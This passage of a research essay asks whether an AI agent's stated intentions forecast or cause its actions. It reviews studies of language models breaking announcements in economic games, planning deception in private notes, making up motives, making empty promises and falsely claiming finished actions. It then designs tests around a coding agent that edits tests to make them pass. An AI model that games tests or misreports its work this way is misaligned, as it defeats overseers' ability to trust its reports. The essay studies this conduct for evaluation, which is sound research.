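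In their other experiment, Yan and colleagues had models produce long lists of guesses at people's heights. As a list grew, the models' internal states predicted the guesses a few places ahead more and more accurately. They interpret this as growing adherence to a plan. But they had turned off random choice, so a model that fell into a repeating cycle of heights would produce the same result. Such a cycle would be the simplest form of the first route, and would involve no plan and no view of what kind of speaker the model is.

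### From answers to intentions

None of the earlier responses in these experiments said what the model would do. A city's latitude doesn't depend on Gemma's answer, so Bayes' rule sets a standard for how much that answer should influence Gemma. No such standard applies to "I will not edit the tests", because the agent's own actions make the sentence true or false. Bratman's account of intentions gives only a looser standard, since it allows for some persistence under pressure. If seeing its earlier words keeps a model from switching, that could be a fault in a quiz but what the developer wants in the payroll job.

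The type of response also differs. Gemma's second answer had the same form as its first, so it could keep to the first by giving the same letter again. An agent that has refused to edit tests goes on to read files, write code and run commands, none of which repeats the refusal. When Armstrong changed only the question, the direction of the pull became unpredictable. Barkett and colleagues came closest to testing conduct when they moved from answers to allocations of money, and there the model's own earlier choice had little influence and pushed slightly the other way. These experiments used different models and tasks, but the most consistent evidence for a pull comes from cases where a model can stay consistent by repeating itself or staying on the same topic.

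The distance between a stated intention and the later behavior may matter too. In most of these experiments, the second response came one or two turns after the first. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps between refusing to change the tests and running out of fixes to try, and by then the context contains far more about failing tests than about its promise not to change them. Each test failure resembles the opposing advice that made GPT-4o drop its visible answer in 83.8% of cases.

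But a stated intention might influence a model more than a quiz answer does. Gemma's answer about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak contains no guidance on how to act, whereas "I will not edit the tests" reads like an instruction, and developers train models to follow the instructions in their context. The statement also describes a choice, and choice increased the effect in the essay experiment. The experiments on answers therefore cannot set even an upper limit on the statement effect in the payroll job, and they don't support a figure like the 58 points in the invented test.

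## When models do not do what they announced

Several teams have had language models play the kind of games that economists use to study cheap talk. These games resemble the payroll job more closely than a quiz does, because the model sees a statement about its own next action and then either follows it or doesn't. Models often act differently from what they announced, even though the announcement is still in the context.

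### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six one-round games. In one of them, three fishermen share a lake and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing. The researchers told the model in the prompt what it had "publicly announced", such as two fish, and what the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do.

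The experimenters assigned the models every possible announcement instead of using ones the models had made. Across all models, games and group sizes, the models acted differently from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of situations.

Some of these departures help everyone, though Shi and colleagues call them all lies. Suppose the model announces that it will catch two fish and the other two fishermen announce four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten in total and the lake collapses. If the model catches only one, the lake survives, the model gets one fish rather than none, and the others keep their four each.

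Assigning the announcements lets the experiment show whether they influence the model. An assigned announcement doesn't depend on what the model was already inclined to do, so if the model keeps to it more often than an indifferent model would, the announcement must have caused the difference. The remaining step is to work out how often an indifferent model would break it.

### The rate for a model that ignores its announcement

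Shi and colleagues do not report how often a model that ignores its own announcement would contradict it, but the rate follows from the number of options in each game. If the other players' announcements stay fixed while the model's own announcement runs through all the options, such a model makes the same choice every time. That choice differs from the announcement half the time in a game with two options and five times in six, or 83.3%, in a game with six. The study has three games of each kind, so the average is (3 × 50% + 3 × 83.3%) / 6 = 66.7%.

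This holds only if each of the model's possible announcements came up equally often against each set of announcements by the others, and if the overall rate weights the six games equally. The appendix supports both conditions. In a two-option game with three players, the model has two possible announcements and the others have three possible combinations (neither, one or both choose the first option). That makes six situations, which matches the published counts of six per model. One table in the appendix gives different counts, but the reported rates for these games, such as 17% and 33%, are multiples of one sixth, as they should be with six situations. Each model's overall rate is the plain average of its rates in the six games.

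The table shows how often five of the models did not follow the announcements assigned to them, averaged over groups of three, four and five players. In the two-option games, players decide whether to volunteer for a task that somebody has to do, whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill, and whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go. In the other games, they choose how many fish to catch, how many tokens to give to a shared pool, and how much effort to make in a team whose reward depends on the member who makes the least effort.

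| Model | Volunteering | Bill | Bar | Fishing | Pool | Effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Announcement ignored* | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 37% | 97% | 56% | 46% | 50% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 59% | 87% | 56% | 83% | 48% | 56.6% |
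| Qwen3-30B | 13% | 34% | 85% | 40% | 0% | 4% | 29.4% |

GPT-5-mini matched the arithmetic in every game and at every group size, as if the line about its announcement had been deleted. When it departed from an announcement, 83% of its short explanations did not mention the announcement, according to the model that Shi and colleagues used to rate them. The announcement had almost as little effect on GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's small difference from the baseline came from the volunteering game, where it departed in 9 of 24 situations rather than 12.

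By contrast, in all 288 situations of the pool game, Qwen3-30B gave exactly the number of tokens it had supposedly announced, though it would always have earned more by giving none. This is a large statement effect, but it may take little to produce, because a model can match the announcement in this game by copying a number from the prompt.

In the bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its own announcement in 23 of 24 situations. The situations form 12 pairs that differ only in that announcement, so a model that ignored it would have departed 12 times. In 11 of the pairs, Claude went to the bar when the prompt said it had announced it would stay home, and stayed home when the prompt said it had announced it would go. The announcement strongly influenced Claude's choice, but toward the opposite action. Self-interest can't explain this, because 11 of the 23 departures would have left Claude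 worse off if the others had done as they said. The two Qwen models behaved similarly, and the reason is unclear.

The average of 56.6% is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. It is only ten points below the rate for a model that ignores its promises, but it combines models and games in which announcing an act made it more likely, had no effect, or made it less likely.

The way Shi and colleagues counted decisions also makes their results harder to interpret. They asked each question five times and recorded the most common answer. A model that gave its announced number twice and three other numbers once each would count as having done what it announced. Qwen3-30B gave the same answer all five times in only 22% of situations, so this method may exaggerate how consistently it followed its announcements. The method could hide a weak effect of announcements on GPT-5-mini. Some records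 look doubtful too. In one published example, Qwen3-30B argues for catching no fish, as announced, but its recorded catch is five.

### A goal that competes with the announcement

The game rules included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", so a model that broke its announcement for a better payoff was following an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave this reason for catching five fish after announcing it would catch none, and added that the rules contained "no enforcement mechanism for announcements". A coding agent faces a similar conflict if it has said "I will not edit the tests" but the developer has told it only to make the tests pass.

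The models were also less willing to break their announcements when doing so would hurt the group. When breaking an announcement would raise a model's own payoff without making the group worse off, the models broke it 72.9% of the time on average. When it would raise the model's payoff but hurt the group, they broke it 38.4% of the time. The two situations mostly arose in different games, so concern for the group may not fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that whether a model keeps its announcement depends on who gains from breaking it.

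In another case the experimenters assigned Claude an announcement of zero fish. Claude explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more," and then caught five. A model can evidently treat a statement as its own without keeping to it. Claude also gave a motive for a choice it had not made, which is a reason not to take a model's account of its motives at face value.

### Plans that the other players cannot see

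In a second study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, and then acted. After each round the agents saw what everybody had said and done, and rated how far they trusted each other. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

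| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The paper gives 0% to 98.6% as the range for a single model, but the two figures come from different models, Claude and Llama. Each model still varied enormously between games, so no single figure for how well a model keeps its word would have predicted what it did in the next game.

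The 66.7% baseline does not apply here because each model chose its own announcements. A low rate of broken announcements also does not prove that the announcements influenced what the model did. In the effort game, Claude's agents all announced full effort and followed through. But full effort is also the most profitable choice for anyone who expects the others to choose it, so Claude could have chosen it regardless of its own announcement.

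When models broke their announcements, they had often said in the private plan that they would. They had done so for well over 90% of the breaches in the three conditions with the most broken announcements (GPT-5.2 and Llama in the bill game, and Llama in the bar game). Shi and colleagues call these breaches premeditated. But when GPT-5.2 went back on its word about volunteering, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time.

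The match between the models' private plans and their actions does not show that the models knew what they would really do. The prompts in the appendix show that each model could see both its private plan and its public announcement when it came to act. The plan was itself a stated intention in the context, so the match could reflect the plan's influence on the act instead of foresight. Shi and colleagues caution that the plans may not reflect what happens inside the model, but they did not run a version in which the model acted without seeing its plan.

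The planning prompt may also have encouraged the breaches. It asked the model what action it planned to take and, separately, what it would say in public, which suggests that the two answers might differ. Such a question effect could account for some of the deception in the plans.

The study is more informative about conflicts between two stated intentions. In the three two-option games, the plan and the announcement disagreed in 4,966 of the 9,000 decisions, calculated from the published percentages. The action matched the plan in about 90% of these cases. The announcement came after the plan, so a model that simply kept to its latest statement would have followed the announcement instead.

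Profit may be part of why models usually followed their plans rather than their announcements, but it doesn't explain Llama's behavior. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish but planned to order the expensive one, and did. Each player gains by doing this because the group shares the extra cost. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish, planned to order the cheap one, and almost always did, though any one of them could have raised its payoff from 3.0 to 6.8 by ordering the expensive dish while the others ordered the cheap one.

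However, models did not always act on their plans. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's plan differed from its announcement in about a fifth of decisions, and it followed the announcement in over 90% of those. Most agents read some of the others' announcements before making their own, so an announcement could also be a revised plan based on better information. Even when the plan and the announcement agreed, models did something else in 28% of decisions in the two-option games. By then they had read everybody's announcements, which could give them good reason to choose differently.

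### When the words move to fit the act

Some models became more truthful over the ten rounds. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the bill game and only 6% in the second, because its agents began to announce the expensive dish, which they had ordered from the start. They earned 2.00 each in nearly every round, which is the payoff when all five order that dish.

In the pool game, Claude's behavior changed too. In the first round, its agents announced that they would give something, then gave nothing. By the last round, they were giving about two tokens each, judging by their earnings, and broke only 8% of their announcements. Repeated play gives an agent a reason to be credible, so the announcements themselves may not have caused this improvement.

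Other agents can lose by taking announcements seriously. In the bill game, a single Llama agent earned 0.02 a round while the four Claude agents in its group earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and ordering the cheap dish when the others said they would. But in another group, two Llama agents earned more than the three GPT-5.2 agents they played with.

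*From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between agents, gives further examples of announcements that the models wrote themselves. In one exchange, Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and it did. In another, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. These exchanges were selected, so they show only that models sometimes do what they announced and sometimes do not. In a third exchange, Claude described both players choosing option A as cooperation, but A meant defecting. A tester would have to treat that as a mistake about what the option meant, not as a broken intention.

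Messages between agents can also make behavior steadier. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play repeated two-option games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Agents switched options between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Much of the drop came from two models that had switched options almost every round without messages.

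This is good evidence that non-binding messages can change what models do, but not that models do what they say they will. An agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would count as perfectly steady. The prompt for each action also included the partner's message, which may have been what steadied the agent.

### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

In all these games, the models could have done what they announced, but an assistant sometimes promises things it cannot do. If a user asks a chatbot for a reminder tomorrow morning, it may answer "I will remind you at 9", although it runs only when the user writes to it. Its stated intention can't influence what it does at 9 if it isn't running then. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out.

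Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests of this kind to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and the prompt did not describe their setup, 45.9% of the replies failed. Most of the failures were empty promises. In the rest, the model falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting the reminder. The automatic checker flagged some replies that human reviewers considered acceptable, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% if all such replies are counted as acceptable. The failure rate was about a quarter for requests taken from real voice commands and 82% for those that asked the model to remember something for next time.

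GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer and much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies. It usually avoided failing by telling the user plainly what it could not do. The same model judged the replies, including its own, so this figure needs an independent check.

Models broke some promises even though they had the means to keep them. When Tang and colleagues gave the four open models a scheduling tool, the models failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. The promise and the missing tool call belonged to the same reply, so nothing had intervened to weaken the promise.

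Telling the models about their setup reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. A model told that it won't be running tomorrow can avoid promising a reminder, but being told this does not make it set one when it can.

A tester has to check whether the agent could have kept a promise it broke, or broken a promise it kept. If a payroll agent can read the test files but not change them, "I will not edit the tests" will come true every time, regardless of what the agent tends to do or whether the statement affects its behavior.

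### What weakens the pull

Incentives are the best supported of the three explanations, because each model's behavior varied so much with what the game rewarded. GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its announcements about the bill, where the game rewarded breaking them, but few about effort, where a team does best when its members make the effort they announce. Incentives do not always determine behavior, however, since Qwen3-30B gave away tokens to match an announcement it had never made.

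An announcement probably also affects a model's behavior less when it is assigned than when the model writes it, though neither study tested this directly. In the first study, the experimenters' prompt reported the announcement, whereas the payroll agent wrote its refusal in its own reply. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. But Gemma held to an answer less when the prompt attributed it to another model, and GPT-4o's essays influenced the model more when it seemed to have chosen what to write. The second study cannot show whether authorship matters, because it also changed the models, the number of rounds and the planning stage.

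A competing private plan is the hardest of the three to assess, because the plan may only have revealed a preference that would have decided the act anyway. It still matters for the payroll agent, because many agents reason in text that the developer never reads, and some services keep that text in the context. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it will edit the tests as a last resort, then tells the developer "I will not edit the tests", its context contains two conflicting intentions. In the games, models usually followed the private one.

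## Designs that separate prediction from influence

A statement such as GPT-5.2's private plan may forecast an act or cause it. To find out which, a tester can change only one thing in the context after the statement and before the act, then compare many runs with and without the change. Most of the designs below work this way.

### Asking in one place and acting in another

The simplest design, which Kocielnik and colleagues recommend for predicting behavior in use, is to ask the agent in one session what it would do and observe it working in another. The tester then directly measures how often the behavior occurs when the agent hasn't been asked about it, and any agreement between the agent's answers and actions can't be due to the answers influencing the actions.

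However, a separate session is a poor way to measure the statement effect. Suppose agreement falls from 90% in shared sessions to 59% in separate ones. Separate sessions remove the agent's answer, but they also remove the developer's explanation of the payroll rules and the files the agent had read, and any of these might have kept it from editing the tests. The agent also made its prediction from a description of the job, which may have left out something that affects its behavior, such as the deadline. A memory file can cause the opposite problem by carrying the answer into the new session.

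A tester can separate an agent's prediction from its influence by copying the context. She lets the job run until the agent has read the code, then saves the whole conversation and the project's files and starts two branches from that point. In one, she asks the agent whether it will edit the tests, records the answer and stops. In the other, the agent continues the job without being asked the question. The answer is a prediction about the exact situation in the second branch, but it can't have influenced what happened there because it was never in that branch's context.

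The researcher needs many runs of each branch because the agent's choices are partly random, so even a well-informed prediction will sometimes fail. The copy must be complete, including the agent's earlier reasoning and any files it had changed, so that both branches start from the same state. When she asks for the prediction also matters, because an agent can probably predict itself better once its repairs have begun to fail than before it starts work. To measure the question effect, she needs a third branch in which the agent answers and then carries on.

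### Removing the answer

A tester can separate the effect of asking an agent what it will do from the effect of its answer by deleting the answer before the agent acts. Comparing these runs with runs that had no question shows the effect of the question. Comparing them with runs that keep the answer shows the effect of the agent seeing its own answer.

The deletion leaves a gap, which may be a cue. Kumaran and colleagues filled it with "xx" and told the model that its original answer "has been replaced by xx". The notice makes the "xx" less confusing, but it also reveals that somebody is editing the model's replies. This probably matters little in a quiz about latitudes, but an agent that learns that someone has deleted its answer about editing tests might well suspect an experiment. The tester can try several fillers, such as "xx", "Answer recorded" and an empty reply, and check that the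 agent behaves the same way with each.

A stated intention can also remain in the context after the tester deletes the visible reply. A model that reasons before replying may write "I should say that I won't touch the tests" in its reasoning, and some services keep this reasoning in the context. If the reasoning stays there, the tester will underestimate the effect of the answer.

She should therefore check the raw request that her software sends to the model, because the transcript on her screen may omit parts of it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The researchers' software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading saved conversations, and the tags were visible only in the raw requests. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages.

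### Planting an answer, and whether the model notices

To learn what the opposite answer would have done, the tester plants an answer instead of removing one, choosing at random between "I will edit the tests" and "I will not edit the tests". Projects that tempt the model to edit the tests are then equally likely to follow either statement, so a difference in editing beyond chance must come from the statement. The main risk is that the model does not treat the planted words as its own.

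In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025), Jack Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put a random word such as "bread" into their replies. When he then asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically called it an accident.

Lindsey next added the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's internal state before the planted reply. The model became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to check a planted word against what it had been about to produce. This check doesn't require a private record of a decision, because the model's internal state before the reply normally follows from the preceding text.

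The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey tested it on only 50 sentence-word pairs. "Bread" is also a much stranger reply to an unrelated sentence than "I will not edit the tests" is to a question about tests.

Wang and colleagues used more plausible text. They collected harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently across seven wordings of a question, such as liking indie games better than blockbusters, and planted passages arguing for the other option. They then asked the model whether anyone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the planted passages, depending on their position, and never flagged text it had written itself. The rate was lowest when the passage was a complete earlier reply, which is the form a planted intention would take. In 28% of those cases, however, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference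 without flagging anything.

An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to disown a passage, and an unfamiliar preference mainly made them abandon it. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never remarked on planted text, so a tester cannot take an agent's silence as acceptance of the planted statement. Warning models about planted text made them notice more of it, but also made them disown more of their own text.

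The payroll agent answers "I will not" 95% of the time, so only a planted "I will" conflicts with its usual answer. If the agent disregards that planted statement, the tester will measure a smaller statement effect than she would if the agent had really said "I will". She cannot tell from the editing rate alone whether the agent ignores its own statements in general or only the planted one.

The researcher can make the agent less likely to recognize a planted answer as foreign by using answers it has actually given, which are in its own style. If she asks the question 1,000 times in copies of the job, she should get about 50 answers of "I will", which she can plant at random alongside 50 of the refusals. After each run, she can ask in another copy whether the agent wrote the statement. Asking the same about answers she left alone shows how often the agent wrongly disowns its own words. She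 should keep the runs in which it denies writing the statement, because most of them would probably be "I will" runs and dropping them would undo the random assignment.

### Changing the speaker, the question or the stakes

If a planted statement changes what the agent does, the tester can check whether it matters who said it by attributing the same sentence to another model. The comparison fails if she changes anything else, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. Putting both versions in the same place is safer, for example in a project log that reads "In an earlier session, you wrote" or "In an earlier session, another agent wrote". But a logged statement may have less effect than a reply in the agent's own turn, so she still needs a version with the statement planted there.

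Asking about an unrelated act shows whether the subject of the question matters. Suppose the agent becomes just as careful with the tests when the tester asks "Will you rename the log files?" as when she asks about the tests themselves. The extra exchange, or the suspicion of being tested, would then be enough to explain the question effect. The two questions should be equally long and come at the same point. "Will you delete the error log?" would be a poor control, because an agent that refuses may then act like a careful engineer in other ways.

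The tester can also change the incentives after the statement. Suppose the developer then says that the client wants to see every test pass by five o'clock, and this message raises editing from 40% to 60% in runs with no statement. If editing rises only from 12% to 15% in runs with a planted refusal, the refusal also reduces the effect of the pressure. If it rises from 12% to 32%, the refusal still reduces editing, but the pressure adds the same 20 percentage points as it does without a statement.

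The wording of the new message can spoil this test. "Get them to pass, whatever it takes" sounds like permission, so an agent that then edits the tests may think the developer has released it from its refusal. The test also compares two differences, so it needs four groups of runs instead of two, and about twice as many runs in each group for the same precision.

### Asking after the act

A question asked after the act cannot influence what the agent does, but the agent can read what it has just done, and this can influence its answer.

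*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), an independent web publication, reports a preregistered experiment on the order of answers and explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated 30 quantities after reading a misleading figure, such as a population of 54 million for Senegal, which has about 18 million people. Either before or after giving the estimate, they also listed anything in the prompt that could bias it. The experimenters predicted that the models would mention the misleading figure more often if they made the list first. The prediction failed, because the models mentioned it in 100% of cases when they made the list first and 99.4% when they gave the estimate first.

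In a second preregistered test, the models had to list only what had actually changed their estimate. They now mentioned the figure in 8.9% of cases when the list came before the estimate and 5.0% when it came after. They mentioned it in 42% of the 24 runs where the estimate had clearly moved toward the figure, and in 4.5% of the other 336. The wording apparently mattered far more than the order. A tester should therefore ask the agent whether it will edit the tests rather than whether it might, since any agent with access to the files could truthfully say that it might.

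These results need a more careful replication. The scoring became stricter when the wording changed, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison of 24 runs with 336 was not part of the registered plan. The paper's opening section describes a difference between "before" and "after" that its results rule out. Both requests were in the same prompt, so the request for an explanation was already in context when the models made their estimates. To rule out an effect of the question, the tester has to send it only after the agent has finished the task.

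### Solomon's four groups

Psychologists met a similar problem when they tested people before and after a treatment. A test before a lesson, for example, may show pupils what to pay attention to, so that they learn more from the lesson than they otherwise would. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed dividing people at random into four groups. Two groups take the first test. One of these and one of the other two then get the lesson, and all four take the final test.

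In their guide to experimental designs, Campbell and Stanley recommend arranging the final scores from Solomon's design in a two-by-two table. The table shows the average effect of the lesson, the average effect of the first test, and whether the first test changed the lesson's effect. Health researchers worry that questionnaires can have similar effects. In *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) reviewed studies that used Solomon's design to test for them.

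For the payroll agent, the request for a prediction takes the place of the first test. Suppose the developer wants to know whether it helps to add the instruction "Report any test you cannot satisfy". With invented numbers, the agent might edit the tests at these rates:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not asked for a prediction | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
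| Agent asked for a prediction | 13% | 10% | −3 points |

A tester who always asks for a prediction first would conclude that the instruction is nearly useless, but it prevents more than a third of the edits for customers, who never ask for one. The average change of 9 points is not a good estimate of the effect in either situation.

Campbell and Stanley point out that Solomon's design takes more than twice the effort of comparing two groups without a first test, and that the two-group comparison is often enough. A tester who only wants to know how the instruction works for customers can leave out the bottom row, the two groups that take the first test. All four groups are worth the effort when she also wants to interpret older experiments that always included a first test.

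With a language model, the tester can also separate the effect of the question from that of the answer by dividing the bottom row further into runs with the answer removed, runs with a planted refusal and runs with a planted "I will".

### Judging accuracy without influence

Once an agent's predictions can no longer affect its behavior, a tester can measure how accurate they are. High accuracy still does not show that the agent knows anything particular about itself, because anyone familiar with AI assistants might have predicted its behavior equally well.

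Blandfort and Pawar dealt with this by comparing each model's predictions with predictions obtained in other ways. The tester can do the same by asking the payroll agent how often capable AI agents in general would edit the tests on each project, and asking other models what they would do themselves. She can also give an outside model the agent's record on earlier projects and have it predict what the agent will do on the rest. If these predictions are as accurate as the agent's own, its answers are no evidence of special self-knowledge. The comparison is fair only if all the models have the same information, so an outside model that has seen the agent's record should be compared with the agent after it has seen that record too.

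She also needs to know how good a prediction could be. With five runs per project, the measured editing rates are rough, so even a perfect predictor would not match them exactly. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation such a predictor could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They then used other models' behavior to estimate how much self-knowledge could explain. Suppose the ceiling is 0.8 and other models' editing rates have a correlation of 0.6 with the agent's. The models then share (0.6 / 0.8)², or 56%, of the measurable variation, which leaves at most 44% for self-knowledge to explain. For reward hacking, Blandfort and Pawar put the remainder at only about 10%, so failing tests may give an agent little chance to show self-knowledge.

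If the developer trains the agent on its prediction scores, he must keep it from earning a good score by making its own predictions come true. For systems that only answer questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design called a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it against what then happens. When people do see the answer, the oracle gets no score. It therefore does best by stating what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two parallel versions of the world. The reward depends only on the version in which nobody reads the answer, so the system gains nothing by influencing the version in which people read it.

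Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 with the forecast hidden, a public forecast of 6 therefore led to a profit of 7.8. The network was trained only on the hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its public forecasts remained wrong. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct if published, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but 4.5 too high if hidden.

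Hiding the payroll agent's answer from the developer would not be enough, because the agent itself reads the answer and may respond to it. The tester has to ask in one branch and score the answer against another branch where the agent works without being asked. The best answer under the quadratic rule is then 40%, the unasked rate, whereas it was 0% when she scored answers in shared sessions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the second answer could influence the outcome instead. Similarly, the scored branch must not contain a note in which another copy of the agent says what it will do.

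Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world where no answer is given, and anyone who reads it is no longer in that world. He prefers answers that remain true after people read them, but there may be several. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the oracle announced it. An oracle that picked one would be choosing her odds, so Heitzig wants it to report a set of values chosen by a fixed rule. His objection holds for a developer who asks the agent at the start of every session. Customers who never ask are still in the world without an answer, so the tester needs the counterfactual answer for them.

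### A protocol for the payroll agent

The tester can combine these designs in one experiment. She prepares 70 projects with tests that the agent will find hard to pass honestly. A short pilot without any questions should confirm that it edits the tests in some runs and not in others. For each project she saves a copy of the conversation and files just after the agent has read the code, and every run starts from that copy. There are six arms, or groups of runs:

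| Arm | What she adds before the agent continues |
|---|---|
| No question | Nothing |
| Unrelated question | "Will you rename the log files?" and the agent's answer |
| Answer removed | The question about tests, with a neutral filler in place of the answer |
| Own answer | The question about tests and the agent's answer |
| Planted refusal | The question about tests and "I will not edit the tests" |
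| Planted "I will" | The question about tests and "I will edit the tests" |

Each project gets five runs in every arm, for 350 runs per arm and 2,100 in total. The tester shuffles the order of the runs so that a model update or a service fault is unlikely to affect one arm much more than another. She also varies the wording of the question and the planted statements, using each wording equally often in every arm that needs it. Campbell and Stanley recommend this kind of variety because an effect that appears with only one wording may come from an irrelevant detail of that wording.

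**Outcome.** A script compares the test files before and after each run and records whether the agent changed, deleted or disabled a test. It does this without using the agent's account of the run or any information about which arm the run belongs to. The tester separately counts runs in which the agent wrote the expected answers straight into the payroll program, since an agent that refuses to edit the tests might cheat this way instead. Runs that crash stay in their assigned arm, and the tester decides beforehand how to count them.

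**Analysis.** She chooses the comparisons in advance, mainly the question effect and the statement effect. She calculates each difference within each project and then averages across projects, because five runs on the same project give less information than runs on five different ones. To measure accuracy, she compares the answers from the "answer removed" and "own answer" arms with what the agent did on the same projects when nobody asked. She then compares that accuracy with the score for always answering "I will not" and with the accuracy of other models' predictions.

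**Sample size.** Suppose the true rates are 40% with no question and 30% with the answer removed. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of runs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353.

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and the 80%. About 350 runs per arm are therefore enough, provided the effect does not vary too much between projects. A few dozen runs would be enough to detect the 58-point statement effect in the invented test. Detecting a difference between 40% and 35% would take nearly 1,500 runs per arm, and detecting one between 2% and 1% would take about 2,300, which is a serious obstacle when studying models that rarely edit tests. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across three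 main comparisons, the tester needs about 470 runs per arm instead of 350.

Seventy projects is a small sample for measuring self-knowledge. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.33 between the agent's answers and its behavior when it isn't asked. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the same probability would take nearly 200 projects. If she can build more projects, it is better to add them and run each one fewer times.

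The results would support the four explanations for a match as follows:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A common cause produces the answer and the act | The agent says "I will" more often on the projects where it edits the tests unasked |
| The answer influences the act (statement effect) | The agent edits the tests more often after a planted "I will" than after a planted refusal |
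| The question influences the act (question effect) | The editing rate with the answer removed differs from the rate with no question |
| The answer matches a common behavior by chance | The answers predict unasked behavior no better than "I will not" every time, and neither the question nor the planted statements change the editing rate |

If the unrelated question changes the editing rate as much as the question about tests does, the effect of asking has little to do with tests. If the agent's answers about itself predict what it does when it isn't asked, the tester still has to check whether its answers about AI agents in general predict this equally well. The answers about itself would suggest self-knowledge only if they predicted its behavior better than those general answers do, and better than other models do with the same information.

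If she finds a statement effect, she can run a second experiment with the logged statements to see whether it matters who made them. With 350 runs in each of its four arms, she could detect a difference of about 15 points between the effect of the agent's own words and the effect of another agent's. To find out how long the effect lasts, she could also vary the number of steps between the statement and the first failing test, using separate runs for each distance.
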